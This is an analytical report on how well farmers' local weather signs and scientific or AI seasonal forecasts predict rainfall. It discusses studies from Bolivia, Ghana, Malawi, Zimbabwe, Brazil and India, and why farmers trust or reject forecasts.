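Farmers on the Bolivian Altiplano, the high plain south of Lake Titicaca, also look under rocks before dawn on 24 June. They take moisture there as a sign of a wet season to come. In *Validating local meteorological forecast knowledge in the Bolivian Altiplano*, Gilles, García and colleagues (2022) compared that night's minimum temperature with annual rainfall at four weather stations. They used temperature because they had no historical record of damp stones, and moist air releases heat as it condenses, which keeps the night warmer. The data ran from 1980 to 2015 at three stations and from 1980 to 2010 at the fourth.

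They report a correlation of 0.775 and say the temperature explains 55.5% of the variation in rainfall. (The square of 0.775 is about 60%, so one of these figures may be slightly off.) Either way, the correlation is remarkably strong for one night's temperature, and much stronger than the one for the Pleiades.

Gilles and colleagues seem to have calculated one correlation for all four stations together, which may make it too strong, because some places are both warmer and wetter than others. If a lakeside village always had a low of −2°C on San Juan and 800 mm of rain a year, and a village on the plain always had −12°C and 350 mm, the correlation across the two would be perfect, but neither village could use the temperature to predict the next year's rain. Separate correlations for each station would show how much of the relationship remains.

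The same farmers use flowers to decide when to plant. Certain wild plants flower up to three times between August and October, and each flowering matches a possible planting date. If frost kills the first flowers, farmers don't plant early. Weather records for 2009 to 2011 were broadly consistent with this practice, with dry periods tending to follow hard frosts. That's encouraging, but three years of records from two stations are too few to show how often the sign fails.

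### Twelve forecasters in northern Ghana

Nyadzi tested forecasts made by farmers themselves. He recruited 12 experienced farmers from 12 communities in the Kumbungu district, and their neighbours helped choose the best forecasters. Each farmer forecast the season at a workshop in March 2017, before the rains. From April to October, they also measured the rain with gauges made from plastic bottles and sent a daily forecast through a phone app with pictures for people who don't read.

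He left out one group, the *sabanda* (bearers of rain knowledge), who rely on what they regard as a divine gift instead of on signs. Their communities consider them extraordinarily good at forecasting seasons, so the study didn't test the people with the highest reputation for it.

In the daily forecasts, the farmers correctly predicted 30% of rainy days on average, and the national agency 34%. Nyadzi describes this as getting one rainfall event in three right, but that leaves out false alarms. In his combined counts for all 12 communities, the farmers also forecast rain on 25% of dry days, which gives an HK score of about 0.06. The agency scored about 0.05 against the same gauges. Both scores are close to no skill, and it isn't obvious why they are so far below the 0.46 and 0.59 that Sutanto and colleagues later measured in northern Ghana.

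To combine the two sources, Nyadzi first turned the farmers' forecasts into probabilities by counting heads. Seven of the 12 expected a near-normal season in 2017, so he gave that category 58%. He then took a weighted average, using the daily hit rates as weights:

combined chance = (0.30 × farmers' chance + 0.34 × agency's chance) / 0.64

For near-normal rain in 2017, this gives (0.30 × 58% + 0.34 × 35%) / 0.64, or 46%.

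| Season and source | Above normal | Near normal | Below normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, farmers | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| 2017, agency | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 2017, combined | 36% | 46% | 18% |
| 2018, farmers | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2018, agency | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 2018, combined | 42% | 34% | 24% |

Rainfall was near normal in 2017 and above normal in 2018. The farmers favoured the right category both times and gave it a higher chance than the agency did. But someone choosing at random from three categories would be right twice in a row one time in nine.

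The combined forecast came second both years. A weighted average always lies between the two numbers that go into it, so in any one season the combined forecast gives the actual outcome a lower chance than the better source does. Averaging helps over many seasons if the farmers are better in some and the agency in others, but two seasons are too few to tell whether that is the case.

The weights are also questionable, because they come from daily forecasts and are weak evidence of who predicts seasons better. In practice they hardly matter, as Nyadzi acknowledges, since 0.30 and 0.34 are almost equal. A bigger problem is that the method treats the share of farmers who agree on a forecast as its probability. If all 12 farmers watched the same baobab trees and agreed, the method would give their forecast a 100% chance, however unreliable baobabs are as a guide.

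The combined forecast looked better for daily rain. When it gave more than a 50% chance of rain, it rained 59% of the time, compared with 45% for the farmers and 38% for the agency. These figures are averages of five monthly percentages, so a month with very few rain forecasts counts as much as a month with many. They also don't show how much rain each source missed.

Even the outcome for 2017 depends on where the rain was measured. The agency's station in Tamale recorded 741.8 mm, less than 2 mm above the cut-off for a below-normal season. The farmers' gauges recorded between 492 and 1,563 mm. By those readings, four communities had a below-normal season, five near normal and three above normal. Some of the spread may come from inaccuracies in the homemade gauges, but no single forecast for the district could have been right for all 12 communities.

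When Nyadzi scored each community separately, the farmers and the agency each got the rainfall category right in five of 12. The farmers were right about the week of onset in four communities and the agency in three. The farmers did clearly better on the end of the rains, which they got right in five communities and the agency in none, although the farmers had no signs for it and relied on experience.

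Nyadzi also interviewed 108 rice farmers, and 93% preferred a single combined forecast to comparing two forecasts themselves. Most already compared the two and were confused when the forecasts disagreed. But 99% said they would use a combined forecast only if it proved reliable, and two seasons are too few to establish that.

### Wind and drought in Malawi

Streefkerk, van den Homberg and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualising seasonal climate forecasts by integrating local knowledge on drought in Malawi*, got around the shortage of records much as the Bolivian study did. They asked 118 farmers in ten focus groups which signs point to a dry season, then looked for those signs in decades of weather data.

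The farmers described strong south-easterly winds called *mwera*, which are normal in June and July but a bad sign from September to November. They also worry about a hot June or a cold October. When asked what a drought is, they mentioned low total rainfall, but also late rains, dry spells, few rainy days and a short season. A three-category forecast covers only total rainfall.

The researchers built a simple voting model. Each measure of wind, temperature or El Niño counts as a vote for drought if it crosses a threshold, and the model forecasts drought if the average vote across the three groups is at least half. The researchers used a computer search to find the thresholds that would have produced the fewest mistakes, then tested the model on years they had held back.

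Nine of 11 weather stations had enough useful measures to run the model for dry spells. It had skill at one of the nine by June, five by July and all nine by August, about three months before the rains. For the onset of the rains, it had skill at four of nine stations by June and seven by September. For an overall drought index, El Niño mattered most, and wind speed was the only one of the farmers' signs that helped. This suggests using Pacific conditions to predict how much rain will come and local conditions to help predict when.

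The test was easy to pass, however. Streefkerk and colleagues tried four or five definitions of a late onset or a season with many dry spells, and counted a station as a success if the model beat chance on at least one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of at least one success. The researchers also seem to have picked the measures using all the years, including those they later held back.

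The farmers' signs didn't always match the data. Farmers expect strong winds in October and November to bring dry spells, but windier Novembers had fewer of them. They also expect cold weather before the season to delay the rains, but at the stations with a clear pattern, hotter weather came before a late start. Other signs did match. The study supports the farmers' view that wind and temperature matter, but not all of their interpretations.

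Farmers don't always agree either. A presentation from the Integrated Drought Management Programme (IDMP, 2024) describes one Malawian focus group that expected drought when the moon had no ring around it and another that expected the opposite. Each interpretation may be right in its own area, or one group may be wrong. Either way, an adviser that applied one interpretation to the whole country would mislead somebody.

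### How many seasons would settle it?

A daily forecaster can check 100 forecasts against the weather in one rainy season, but a seasonal forecaster can check only one a year. Adding more farmers from the same district doesn't help much because they all experience the same season.

Suppose a sign correctly predicts whether a season will be good or bad 65% of the time, the accuracy that Orlove and colleagues suggest for the Pleiades. A researcher would need about 67 seasons to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% threshold, that the sign beats a coin toss. Showing that it beats a scientific forecast with 60% accuracy would take nearly 600 seasons. A comparison over one season therefore can't establish the skill of either method.

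Scientists can partly get around this by running today's model on past years, as if each season were still to come, but nobody can do that with a farmer's judgement. Gilles and colleagues similarly point out that comparisons of local knowledge with weather data typically cover only a year or two, which is too short to work out probabilities. Their solution is to find the physical cause of a sign and look for that cause in old weather records, which is probably the best approach available. It works for cloud, frost and wind, but they couldn't find a consistent way to do it for foxes or birds.

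Asking farmers which signs are reliable is much easier, but it's a poor substitute. In Ghana, the farmers' five most trusted signs of daily rain included earthworms, clouds and ducks, but none of these three was among the five that did best when Nyadzi counted the results. Farmers' memories of seasonal signs are unlikely to be more accurate, since they have far fewer chances to notice a mistake.

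### Signs that stop working

Even a sign that worked for centuries can fail, most simply by disappearing. IDMP reports that some of the plants and animals Malawians used for forecasting have died out locally because of deforestation and changes in the climate. In Kumbungu, butterflies did best of all the daily signs, with rain following five of the 11 forecasts based on them, but farmers used them least because they are becoming rare.

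A sign that still appears but no longer means the same thing is worse than one that disappears, because a farmer notices when the butterflies are gone. In Gujarat, in western India, farmers expect the monsoon about a month and a half after the golden shower tree reaches full flower, and the agronomist Purshottambhai Kanani found that this worked well in the years he studied. Suppose warmer springs made the tree flower ten days earlier while the monsoon still came at its usual time. Farmers who trusted the tree would expect the rain ten days too soon and might lose their seed.

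The Bolivian flower sign works because frost kills the first flowers in some years but not in others. It could also fail if warming made those frosts rare. The first flowers would then survive almost every year, and farmers following the sign would almost always plant early.

Streefkerk and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that wind and temperature signs still had predictive value in recent data, and argue that climate change isn't making them less reliable. But they analysed about 40 years of data together, so their results can't show whether a sign worked better in 1985 than in 2015. Physical signs like these may well stay reliable for longer than signs that depend on a particular tree or insect.

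Local knowledge also disappears when people stop using it, and an adviser can't then defer to it. Around 2000, more than 90% of farmers in the two Bolivian municipalities that Gilles and colleagues studied used local signs to plan their planting. By 2010, the share had fallen to 37% in one and less than 10% in the other. Only seven expert forecasters were left, and all but one were over 70.

### Models learn from the past too

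Scientific forecasts can fail for the same reason. A statistical model that predicts rain from Pacific temperatures relies on El Niño affecting a region as it did before. The Salata Institute notes that El Niño's effects on distant regions are changing as the climate warms. If the link between Pacific temperatures and Andean rain weakened, forecasts from such a model and from farmers who watch the Pleiades would both become less accurate.

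Physical models should cope better because they start from current ocean conditions and calculate what follows. But forecasters often use past seasons to correct the models' errors. In northern Ghana, for example, System 4 forecast too little rain over large areas, and a correction based on the 1980s might not suit the 2020s.

An AI model that learns everything from data is more limited by short records, especially when forecasting seasons. Forty years of records contain about 14,600 days but only 40 rainy seasons at any one place, and there were only about 11 El Niños from 1980 to 2020. A farmer who has worked the same land for 40 years has seen as many seasons there as the records contain, although the model is trained on data from the whole world and she has seen only her own district.

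Researchers can check a model for this problem by training it on the seasons up to 2010, testing it on the ones since, and seeing whether its accuracy has dropped. They can't do this for most local signs, because nobody wrote down when the trees flowered.

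## Why do farmers trust some forecasts and reject others?

Besides accuracy, farmers care whether a forecast fits their own land, whether it arrives before they buy seed, who sends it, and whether they can afford to act on it. They therefore have good reasons to ignore some accurate forecasts. But they can also give up on a useful forecast after one disappointing season, which is usually very weak evidence against it.

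### Trust and measured skill

In 2017, two years before testing the signs in Ada East, Gbangou and colleagues asked 68 farmers there to rate how reliable daily forecasts were. All the farmers used both local forecasts and the national one, which they heard mainly on radio and television.

| | Reliable | Somewhat reliable | Not reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local forecasts | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| National forecast | 22% | 67% | 11% |

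Nearly twice as many farmers called local forecasts reliable as said so of the national forecast, but slightly more also called them unreliable. Farmers seem to have disagreed more about local forecasts, which may be because they relied on different signs. The halo later scored a little better than the national forecast, while most other signs did much worse. Farmers who watched for haloes therefore had better reason to trust their own forecasts than farmers who listened for birds.

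In Bangladesh, by contrast, Sutanto and colleagues report that 78% of respondents considered the scientific rain forecasts accurate or very accurate, compared with 54% for local forecasts, although the two had almost the same measured skill.

The farmers may have been rating a better forecast than the researchers scored, which could explain part of that gap. The farmers saw live forecasts with a resolution of 8 km, while the researchers used archived ones with a resolution of 30 km. The project had also given the farmers the app and trained them to use it before asking for ratings, which may have encouraged polite answers.

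Sutanto and colleagues suggest other reasons. Farmers could easily check the scientific forecast on their phones. They had also spent months at the weather schools discussing the forecasts and the uncertainty in them. About half had farmed for less than ten years, so they may have known the signs less well than older farmers did.

In Ada East, by contrast, farmers heard a broadcast forecast for a zone much bigger than their district, and they couldn't ask the announcer what it meant for them. These differences might explain why they trusted it less, but two places are too few to be sure.

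### Zimbabwe's missing drought

In September 1997, forecasters met in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, to agree on a seasonal forecast for southern Africa. A strong El Niño was developing. They gave Zimbabwe's important January to March rains a 50% chance of being below normal, a 35% chance of being near normal and a 15% chance of being above normal.

Anthony Patt, who later studied how Zimbabwean farmers use forecasts, writes in an article published by Tudor Rose that the media reported the "mother of all El Niños" and warned of catastrophic crop failures. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their fields, some by choice and others because they couldn't get credit. Then near-normal rain fell, and people blamed the national weather service for a smaller harvest than they could have had.

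That season was, if anything, slight evidence that the forecasters had skill. They had given near-normal rain a 35% chance, slightly more than the 33% from climatology. If a farmer had initially thought the forecasters' percentages and climatology's were equally likely to be right, the near-normal rain should have raised her confidence in the forecasters from 50% to 51%.

But many farmers had understood the forecast to mean there would be no rain at all, and that prediction really was wrong. They had good reason to distrust the message they heard, even though it wasn't the one the forecasters had agreed on.

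When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the most likely category a 50% chance, something else will happen in about half of years. Patt says that a single perceived error, in Zimbabwe and earlier in Brazil, could lower trust for years. If farmers treat the most likely outcome as guaranteed, they will soon lose trust in any honest seasonal forecaster.

### Obstacles besides accuracy

In the Tudor Rose article, Patt lists six constraints on the use of seasonal forecasts. The last column below is a judgement about whether a more accurate model would help.

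| Constraint | Example from Zimbabwe | Would more accuracy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Farmers remember the drought that didn't come | Yes, but slowly |
| Legitimacy | Farmers think the forecast is meant to replace their community's own methods, or that it mainly helps the banks that refused them credit | No |
| Scale | A farmer can't tell what a national forecast means for her village | Only if the forecast also covers smaller areas |
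| Understanding | Farmers take a high chance of drought to mean no rain | No |
| Procedures | The forecast goes through national, provincial and local meetings, and farmers get it after buying seed | No |
| Choices | The local store doesn't stock the right seed, or a family has no animals to plough with in time | No |

A better model would therefore do little to solve most of these problems. Patt thought better communication could overcome at least four of them, for example by getting the forecast to farmers within days and explaining what the probabilities mean.

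A forecast can hurt a farmer even when it's accurate. If a bank refuses loans because of a 50% chance of poor rain, it protects itself, but the farmer loses the chance to plant the land the loan would have paid for. She has reason to resent how the bank uses the forecast, but she could still use it herself to decide what to plant on the land she can afford to sow.

Two decades later, farmers still faced many of the same problems. Grey (2019), in *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households*, surveyed 217 households in Zimbabwe's Chirumhanzu district. Most received a seasonal forecast, but 54% of recipients said they didn't understand it. The weather service began issuing its forecasts in August, yet 44% of respondents got theirs less than a month before the rains. Another article from Tudor Rose describes farmers who were eager to use forecasts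 but received them too late to change their plans.

The weather service also told Grey that, with its limited airtime, it would have to cover 57 districts in two minutes. Farmers could buy text-message forecasts for $1.50 a month, but only 1% of households used them, and the forecasts were too general to be much use on one farm.

When Grey asked about accuracy, 24% called the forecasts accurate, 40% fair and 36% inaccurate. A civil protection official said they were usually 50% to 75% accurate, so "fair" was probably a reasonable answer. But more than half hadn't understood the forecast, so it's hard to know what people were rating.

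### Explaining the forecast in person

Patt and his colleagues Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata first checked whether farmers could use probabilities. Almost 100 subsistence farmers bet on a roulette wheel that was half red and half green. A winning bet paid two Zimbabwean dollars on red and three on green, so the best strategy was to bet on green every time. At first, almost everyone placed some bets on red. By the end, almost half bet only on green, including close to 60% of the women and just over 30% of the men.

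In another game, the farmers chose between maize, which paid five dollars in good rains and nothing in a drought, and millet, which paid three dollars in good rains and two in a drought. If *p* is the chance of good rains, maize pays 5*p* on average and millet pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so maize pays more when *p* is above 50%. The farmers changed their choices as the researchers varied *p*.

With these payoffs, the 1997 forecast would have favoured neither crop, if below-normal rain counts as drought and anything else as good rains. It wouldn't have been a reason to leave fields empty.

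From 2000 to 2004, the team held yearly workshops in four farming communities and invited about 50 farmers to each. Farmers began by describing the previous season, including the forecast, the rain that fell and the crops that did best. They then presented their own signs for the coming season, and the researchers presented the scientific forecast and compared it with those signs. Everyone used local rainfall records to translate the forecast's probabilities into amounts of rain, and agricultural officers suggested suitable seeds and planting dates.

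The farmers said that being able to ask questions made them more confident in the forecast. They also valued the radio forecast more once they realised it was essentially the same one. Their greater confidence was a sensible response to understanding the forecast better, but it wasn't evidence that the forecast was accurate, because a good workshop might have made them equally confident in a worse one.

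Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005) compared harvests in *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers*. They surveyed households in 2003 and 2004, including people who hadn't attended a workshop, and got usable data from 495. They compared each farmer's yields with that farmer's past yields because soils and farms differ.

According to Patt's account for Tudor Rose, farmers who said they had changed their plans because of the forecast did 18.7% better on this measure in 2004, a year of near-normal rain. In the dry year before, their lead was 3.6% and could easily have been due to chance. An Associated Press report by Schmid gives the dry-year gain as 0.3%. The average over both years was 9.4%.

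The forecast helped more in the better year. Schmid reports that farmers often leave some land unplanted when they don't know what to expect, and that they planted more of it when the forecast was for normal rain. In the dry year, some planted early to leave time to replant, and others changed crop varieties, but there was less to gain.

It's unclear how much of the better harvest came from the forecast. Farmers decided for themselves whether to use it, and those who did may have had more money for seed or animals to plough with that year. Comparing farmers with their own past accounts for lasting differences between them, such as better soil, but not for new advantages. Farmers with good harvests may also have been more likely to remember following the forecast.

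Workshop attendance had a similar problem. Raloff reports in *Science News* that the team chose farmers at random, but in two of the four communities, those who came were unusually good farmers. The researchers excluded these communities when measuring the effect of attendance. In the other two, most people who attended used the forecast, compared with about 10% of those who had only heard it elsewhere. The gap is so large that the workshops probably made a difference, though the most interested farmers may still have been the most likely to attend.

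### Withholding seed until the forecast is right

The government of Ceará, a dry state in north-east Brazil, not only explained its forecasts but also controlled when poor farmers received good seed. Its programme Hora de Plantar ("time to plant") supplied the seed only once the state's meteorological agency judged that conditions were right for planting. *The Use of Seasonal Climate Forecasting in Policymaking* (Lemos, Finan and colleagues, 2002) discusses the programme.

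The idea was to stop farmers from wasting seed on a false start to the rainy season. But some preferred to plant with the first rains and sow again if the seedlings died. They couldn't do that while the state held the seed, and they resented losing the decision. Ceará also has forecasters known as rain prophets, who watch ants, birds and trees. Since the 1990s they have announced their forecasts at a yearly meeting in the town of Quixadá, so farmers who doubted the agency had other forecasts to consult.

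A farmer can ignore a bad forecast sent by text message, but in Ceará, a farmer without her own seed had to follow the official judgement even if she could see that her soil was ready. When officials got it wrong, she had good reason to blame them for the loss. The same was true in Zimbabwe for farmers who couldn't borrow. Making people depend on a forecast may get them to follow it, but each mistake then probably damages trust more.

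### How far farmers change their minds

In *Bayesian Herders*, Lybbert, Barrett and colleagues (2007) measured belief more directly among livestock herders in southern Ethiopia and northern Kenya. The minority who had received scientific forecasts changed their expectations of below-normal rain, but not of above-normal rain. Paying more attention to bad news makes sense for herders, since a drought can kill their animals and a wet season requires less preparation.

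The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Telangana, India, which Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) report in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*. For the 2022 monsoon, they offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of its onset and farmers in 50 villages insurance against its late arrival. Farmers in another 100 villages got neither.

Before sharing the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to divide ten beans among periods of about two weeks to show when she expected the monsoon to start (her prior). A farmer who was fairly sure of mid-June might put seven beans there and three in the next period. The team then told farmers in the forecast villages that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, which turned out to be right, and repeated the bean exercise a few weeks later.

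On average, farmers in the control villages expected an onset about ten days away from the forecast. In the forecast villages, the gap was about seven days, 26% smaller. If everyone adjusted in the same proportion, they gave the forecast a weight of about 0.26 and their own view about 0.74. Among the farmers who took up the offer, a little over 85% of the total, the forecast's weight was about 0.3.

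That is much less than the forecast's record would justify. The researchers told farmers that in 37 of the past 50 years it had been within a week of the actual start of the rains. If its errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about six days. The standard deviation of the onset date itself is about 20 days. A farmer who knew only the usual dates should have given the forecast this weight:

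20² / (20² + 6²) = 0.92

Even if her own forecast was normally off by ten days instead of 20, the right weight would have been about 0.7.

The farmers had some reason to be cautious, though. They hadn't used this forecast before and had only the visitors' word for its record. They also heard that it had been right in all of the last ten years, which would happen only about one time in 20 if its usual success rate was 74%. They may have thought this was too good to be true. Answers given with ten beans are also imprecise, so the farmers may have changed their minds more than their answers showed.

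Burlig and colleagues tried to make the forecast credible by working with ICRISAT, a crop research institute with more than 50 years of experience in the state. But every village that was offered the forecast had the same messenger, so the trial can't show how much the institute's reputation helped. Most farmers got their weather information from other farmers, yet the researchers found no sign that the forecast had changed the beliefs of neighbours who hadn't received it.

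### The same forecast as good news and bad

The forecast was for an average monsoon, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early onset and good news for those who had expected a late one. The researchers sorted farmers into three equal groups by when they had expected the monsoon to arrive, and compared each group with control farmers who had similar expectations.

*The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises the results. Farmers who had expected an early monsoon cultivated 22% less land. Those who had expected a late one cultivated 21% more and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton. The middle group, who had already expected roughly the right date, changed neither how much land they cultivated nor what they grew.

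If the researchers had looked only at the average change across all farmers, the increases and decreases would have largely cancelled out, and the forecast might have seemed useless. They might also have assumed that the middle group had rejected the forecast, although those farmers had no reason to change their plans. Because farmers can trust a forecast without changing their plans, the share of Indian farmers who changed theirs after the 2025 forecasts doesn't measure how many trusted the forecasts.

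Farmers with access to the forecast were somewhat better off, with food consumption per person 7% higher. But those who had expected a late monsoon didn't earn clearly higher farm profits, even though they planted and harvested more. Many villages had flooded in July, and when Burlig and colleagues left out the affected farmers, profits followed investment more closely.

Those floods might also have affected trust. The forecast gave the right onset date, but a farmer who planted more because of it and then lost the crop could easily remember it as bad advice. Another who ignored it and had little to lose in the flood might feel she had been right.

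### After a false alarm

Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, tested how farmers react to forecasts that turn out wrong. Farmers used probability forecasts to make decisions in games with real rewards. Those who experienced false alarms came to see the forecasts as less accurate, did worse in later rounds, and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service.

A false alarm is some evidence against a forecast, so trusting it a little less can be reasonable. But the farmers' worse results in later rounds suggest that they overreacted, and bad luck in a game is very weak evidence about the quality of a real service. Brief lessons on probability and climate change had limited effect, and false alarms weakened the benefits.

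Suppose a farmer thinks a new daily forecast is equally likely to be good or useless. Rain follows 70% of the rain forecasts from a good service and only 30% of those from a useless one. After one false alarm, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it's good from 50% to 30%. One correct rain forecast would bring it back to 50%. If seven of its first ten rain forecasts are correct, she should be about 97% sure that it's good.

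A farmer could learn how reliable the forecasts are within a few weeks of the rainy season, but only if she keeps checking them. If she stops after the first false alarm, she won't find out that most later forecasts were right. This may be one reason a single bad forecast can reduce trust for so long. Local signs have an advantage here because she still sees the dew and hears the frogs after they have misled her.

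With seasonal forecasts, trust takes far longer to recover, because they come only once a year and usually stay close to climatology.

### Good and bad reasons to reject a forecast

Some farmers are right to reject a forecast because it's for the wrong place. India's national weather service forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, and newspapers treat this as news for the whole country. But Burlig and colleagues cite research showing almost no correlation between the onset in Kerala and the local onset elsewhere in India. A farmer in Telangana who ignores the Kerala date is using the evidence better than one who plants by it. In 2025, the monsoon reached the south early, and people who therefore expected early rain further north made the same mistake.

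Other farmers believe the forecast but can't risk following it. In Patt's game, when the chance of good rains is 60%, maize pays 3 dollars on average and millet pays 2.6, but maize pays nothing in four seasons out of ten. A family without savings might sensibly choose millet every time, and more evidence that the forecast is accurate wouldn't change that. A farmer who can't get the recommended seed isn't rejecting the forecast either.

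Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust a forecast if there have been enough of them where the farmer lives. If a service has forecast rain 20 times in one season and her field stayed dry 14 of those times, she knows more about its accuracy there than she could learn from a national figure. The model may do well across the district and still do poorly on her side of a hill.

However, it's a mistake to reject a seasonal forecast because its most likely outcome didn't happen once, or to judge a forecast of when the rains will start by a harvest that a flood destroyed. It's also a mistake to compare the forecast's failures only with the successes of local signs.

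A farmer may leave a field unplanted because they have been misled before, can't find seed or have misunderstood the percentages. An adviser usually can't tell which from behaviour alone, so it would have to ask the farmer why.

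## When does an AI weather forecast add to what farmers already know?

An AI forecast adds something when it is more accurate than what the farmer would have expected without it. For the onset of India's monsoon, AI models on their own have outperformed a statistical estimate of farmers' expectations only about a week ahead. Combined with the historical record, they have outperformed it three or four weeks ahead. These comparisons did not include the forecasts that farmers make from local signs.

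Indian farmers usually anticipate the rains from past experience, word of mouth and government bulletins, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), the University of Chicago programme that helped build the 2025 onset forecasts. A forecast for their own area several weeks ahead was therefore new to most of them, though it didn't necessarily help them.

### How a calibrated forecast can do harm

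Some farmers combine a forecast with what they already know. On average, they can't be worse off for receiving it, since they can give it little weight when it's uninformative. Others take it at face value because they assume the forecaster has already considered everything. Aitken and colleagues designed the Indian forecasts mainly to protect the second group.

The farmer in the earlier example gains 20 by planting early if the rains hold and loses 80 if they fail, so she should plant early only when the chance of failure is below 20%. On 100 occasions the model gives a 12% chance of failure, and the rains fail on 12 of them. She also has a sign of her own. The rains fail on eight of the 20 occasions when it appears and on only four of the 80 when it doesn't.

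The farmer gains an average of 12 over all 100 occasions if she follows her sign and plants only on the 80 safer ones. If she takes the forecast at face value, she plants every time and her average gain falls by a third, to 8, even though the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

India spent less than half a US cent per farmer to send its 2025 forecasts, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). Even a message this cheap can do harm, because a farmer who relies on a bad forecast can lose her seed.

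Aitken and colleagues set out when a forecast is safe to take at face value in their Proposition 2. Write ω for the week in which the rains start, *S* for what the farmer and the forecaster both know, and ξ for the forecast, which gives each week *t* a probability ξ(*t*). The forecast has to meet two conditions:

- It is calibrated, or in symbols, P(ω = *t* | ξ) = ξ(*t*).
- It already includes the shared information: P(ω = *t* | ξ, *S*) = P(ω = *t* | ξ). For anyone who has the forecast, learning *S* as well wouldn't change the probability.

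Together these give P(ω = *t* | ξ, *S*) = ξ(*t*). The left side is the probability a farmer would give *t* after combining the forecast perfectly with *S*, and the right side is the probability she gives it if she just adopts the forecast. Since the two are equal, she loses nothing by adopting the forecast.

The proposition has three parts. No farmer is worse off on average for receiving such a forecast. A farmer can be better off only if the forecast contains something she didn't know. If it does, it would improve at least one possible decision, though she may not be facing that decision.

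This guarantee doesn't cover the farmer with the sign, because the forecaster doesn't have her sign and so it isn't part of *S*. Aitken and colleagues accept that no forecast can include every farmer's private information about the weather, so they include only relevant public information, which in India meant the rainfall record and whether the rains had started.

### Probabilities and changed decisions

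Proposition 1 concerns the form of the message. Let *g*(θ, ω) be what a farmer gets from decision θ if the rains start in week ω. Let θ₁ be her best decision when she has the full probabilities, and θ₂ her best decision when she has only a plain statement made from them, such as "no onset in the next two weeks". If the probabilities are calibrated, then on average

E[*g*(θ₁, ω)] ≥ E[*g*(θ₂, ω)]

Turning probabilities into a plain statement discards information that nobody can recover from the statement. This is why the team sent percentages to farmers whose savings and irrigation they couldn't see. The result depends on farmers understanding percentages, so the team also tested the wording.

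A single season's harvests can't show what a forecast is worth, even if farmers who got it are compared with farmers who didn't (Proposition 3). Suppose the forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers pay for precautions, and the flood doesn't come. Those who got the forecast will be poorer that year than those who didn't, however good the advice was.

Aitken and colleagues prove by example that a good forecast can even lower average income (Proposition 4). In the example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. With insurance, she would have 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. She values money by its square root, a common way to represent someone who fears a large loss more than she wants an equal gain. Without a forecast, she is better off uninsured.

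Now a forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and gives it a 50% chance in the rest, and she insures only in the riskier years. Her average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but her average satisfaction, measured by the square root of income, rises from 9 to 9.3. If a study measured only income, the forecast would appear to have hurt her.

Aitken and colleagues prefer to count the farmers who change a decision. Under Proposition 5, if the forecast meets the conditions above, then on average no more farmers change their plans in a season than benefit from the service. They add in Proposition 6 that decisions are easier to measure than harvests, which also depend on pests, prices and luck.

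Farmers who believe a bad forecast also change their plans, so the share of surveyed farmers who changed their plans in 2025 is evidence of benefit only if the forecasts were calibrated and included what the farmers already knew. Checking this requires comparing the forecasts with rainfall records.

### What a farmer expects on 26 June

Forecasters usually test an onset forecast against climatology, the fixed record of when the rains have started in the past. In a late year, this is a poor baseline by the end of June, because it puts most of the probability on weeks that have already passed. Farmers can see from their dry fields that the rains did not start in those weeks.

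Aitken and colleagues replaced it with what they call an "evolving-expectations" model, which is the same record updated each time they make a forecast. They built it in three steps:

1. For each square of two degrees of latitude and longitude, a little over 200 km across, they found the onset date in each of 124 years of rain gauge data.
2. They smoothed those dates by placing a small bell curve on each one and averaging the curves: *f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *N*(*x* − *dᵢ*), where *n* is the number of years, *dᵢ* are the dates and *N* is the bell curve. Without smoothing, a week in which the rains happen never to have started would get no chance at all.
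3. On the day of the forecast, if the rains haven't started, they cut off the part of the curve that has passed and scale up the rest until it adds to 100%.

The last step amounts to one division:

P(starts next week | not started yet) = P(starts next week) / P(starts after today)

In a grid square near 18°N, the fixed record gives a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June. If they haven't started by 26 June, the updated record gives a 42% chance for the same week. Together, these figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years (0.09 / 0.42 ≈ 0.21).

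This makes the test much harder for an AI model. Updating the record improves its Brier score by about ten percentage points at a lead time of one week, without any weather model. An AI model that did equally well would look skilful against the fixed record, but a farmer who knew the usual dates and could see that it hadn't rained would learn nothing from it.

The updated record is only a stand-in for what farmers believe. It may be too strict a benchmark, because no farmer remembers 124 monsoons, and farmers' own expectations in the Telangana trial were off by about ten days. But it may also be too lenient, because it leaves out signs such as dew, wind and flowering trees. A forecast that beats the record would probably help a farmer who relies on memory and the calendar, but might not help one who uses a reliable natural sign.

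### How the AI models did alone

The forecasts began with a comparison of six AI weather models and the European Centre's leading physical model. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) started the models twice a week from May, throughout the early season. Many tests instead start a model shortly before an event known to have happened, which hides most of its false alarms.

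The evaluation focused on central India, where rain-fed farming is widespread, and on 2019 to 2024, years that were not in most of the AI models' training data. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' forecasts of monsoon onset were about two days closer to the actual date than the historical average was. But they gave about as many false alarms as the average did, which matters to farmers who have already sown. At 16 to 30 days, most models matched the average or did worse.

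The longer-range results looked better when the researchers added the years 1965 to 1978, partly because onset dates were more unusual in those years and the historical average was off by about a day more. Since a model's skill is measured against that average, it can rise without the model becoming any more accurate.

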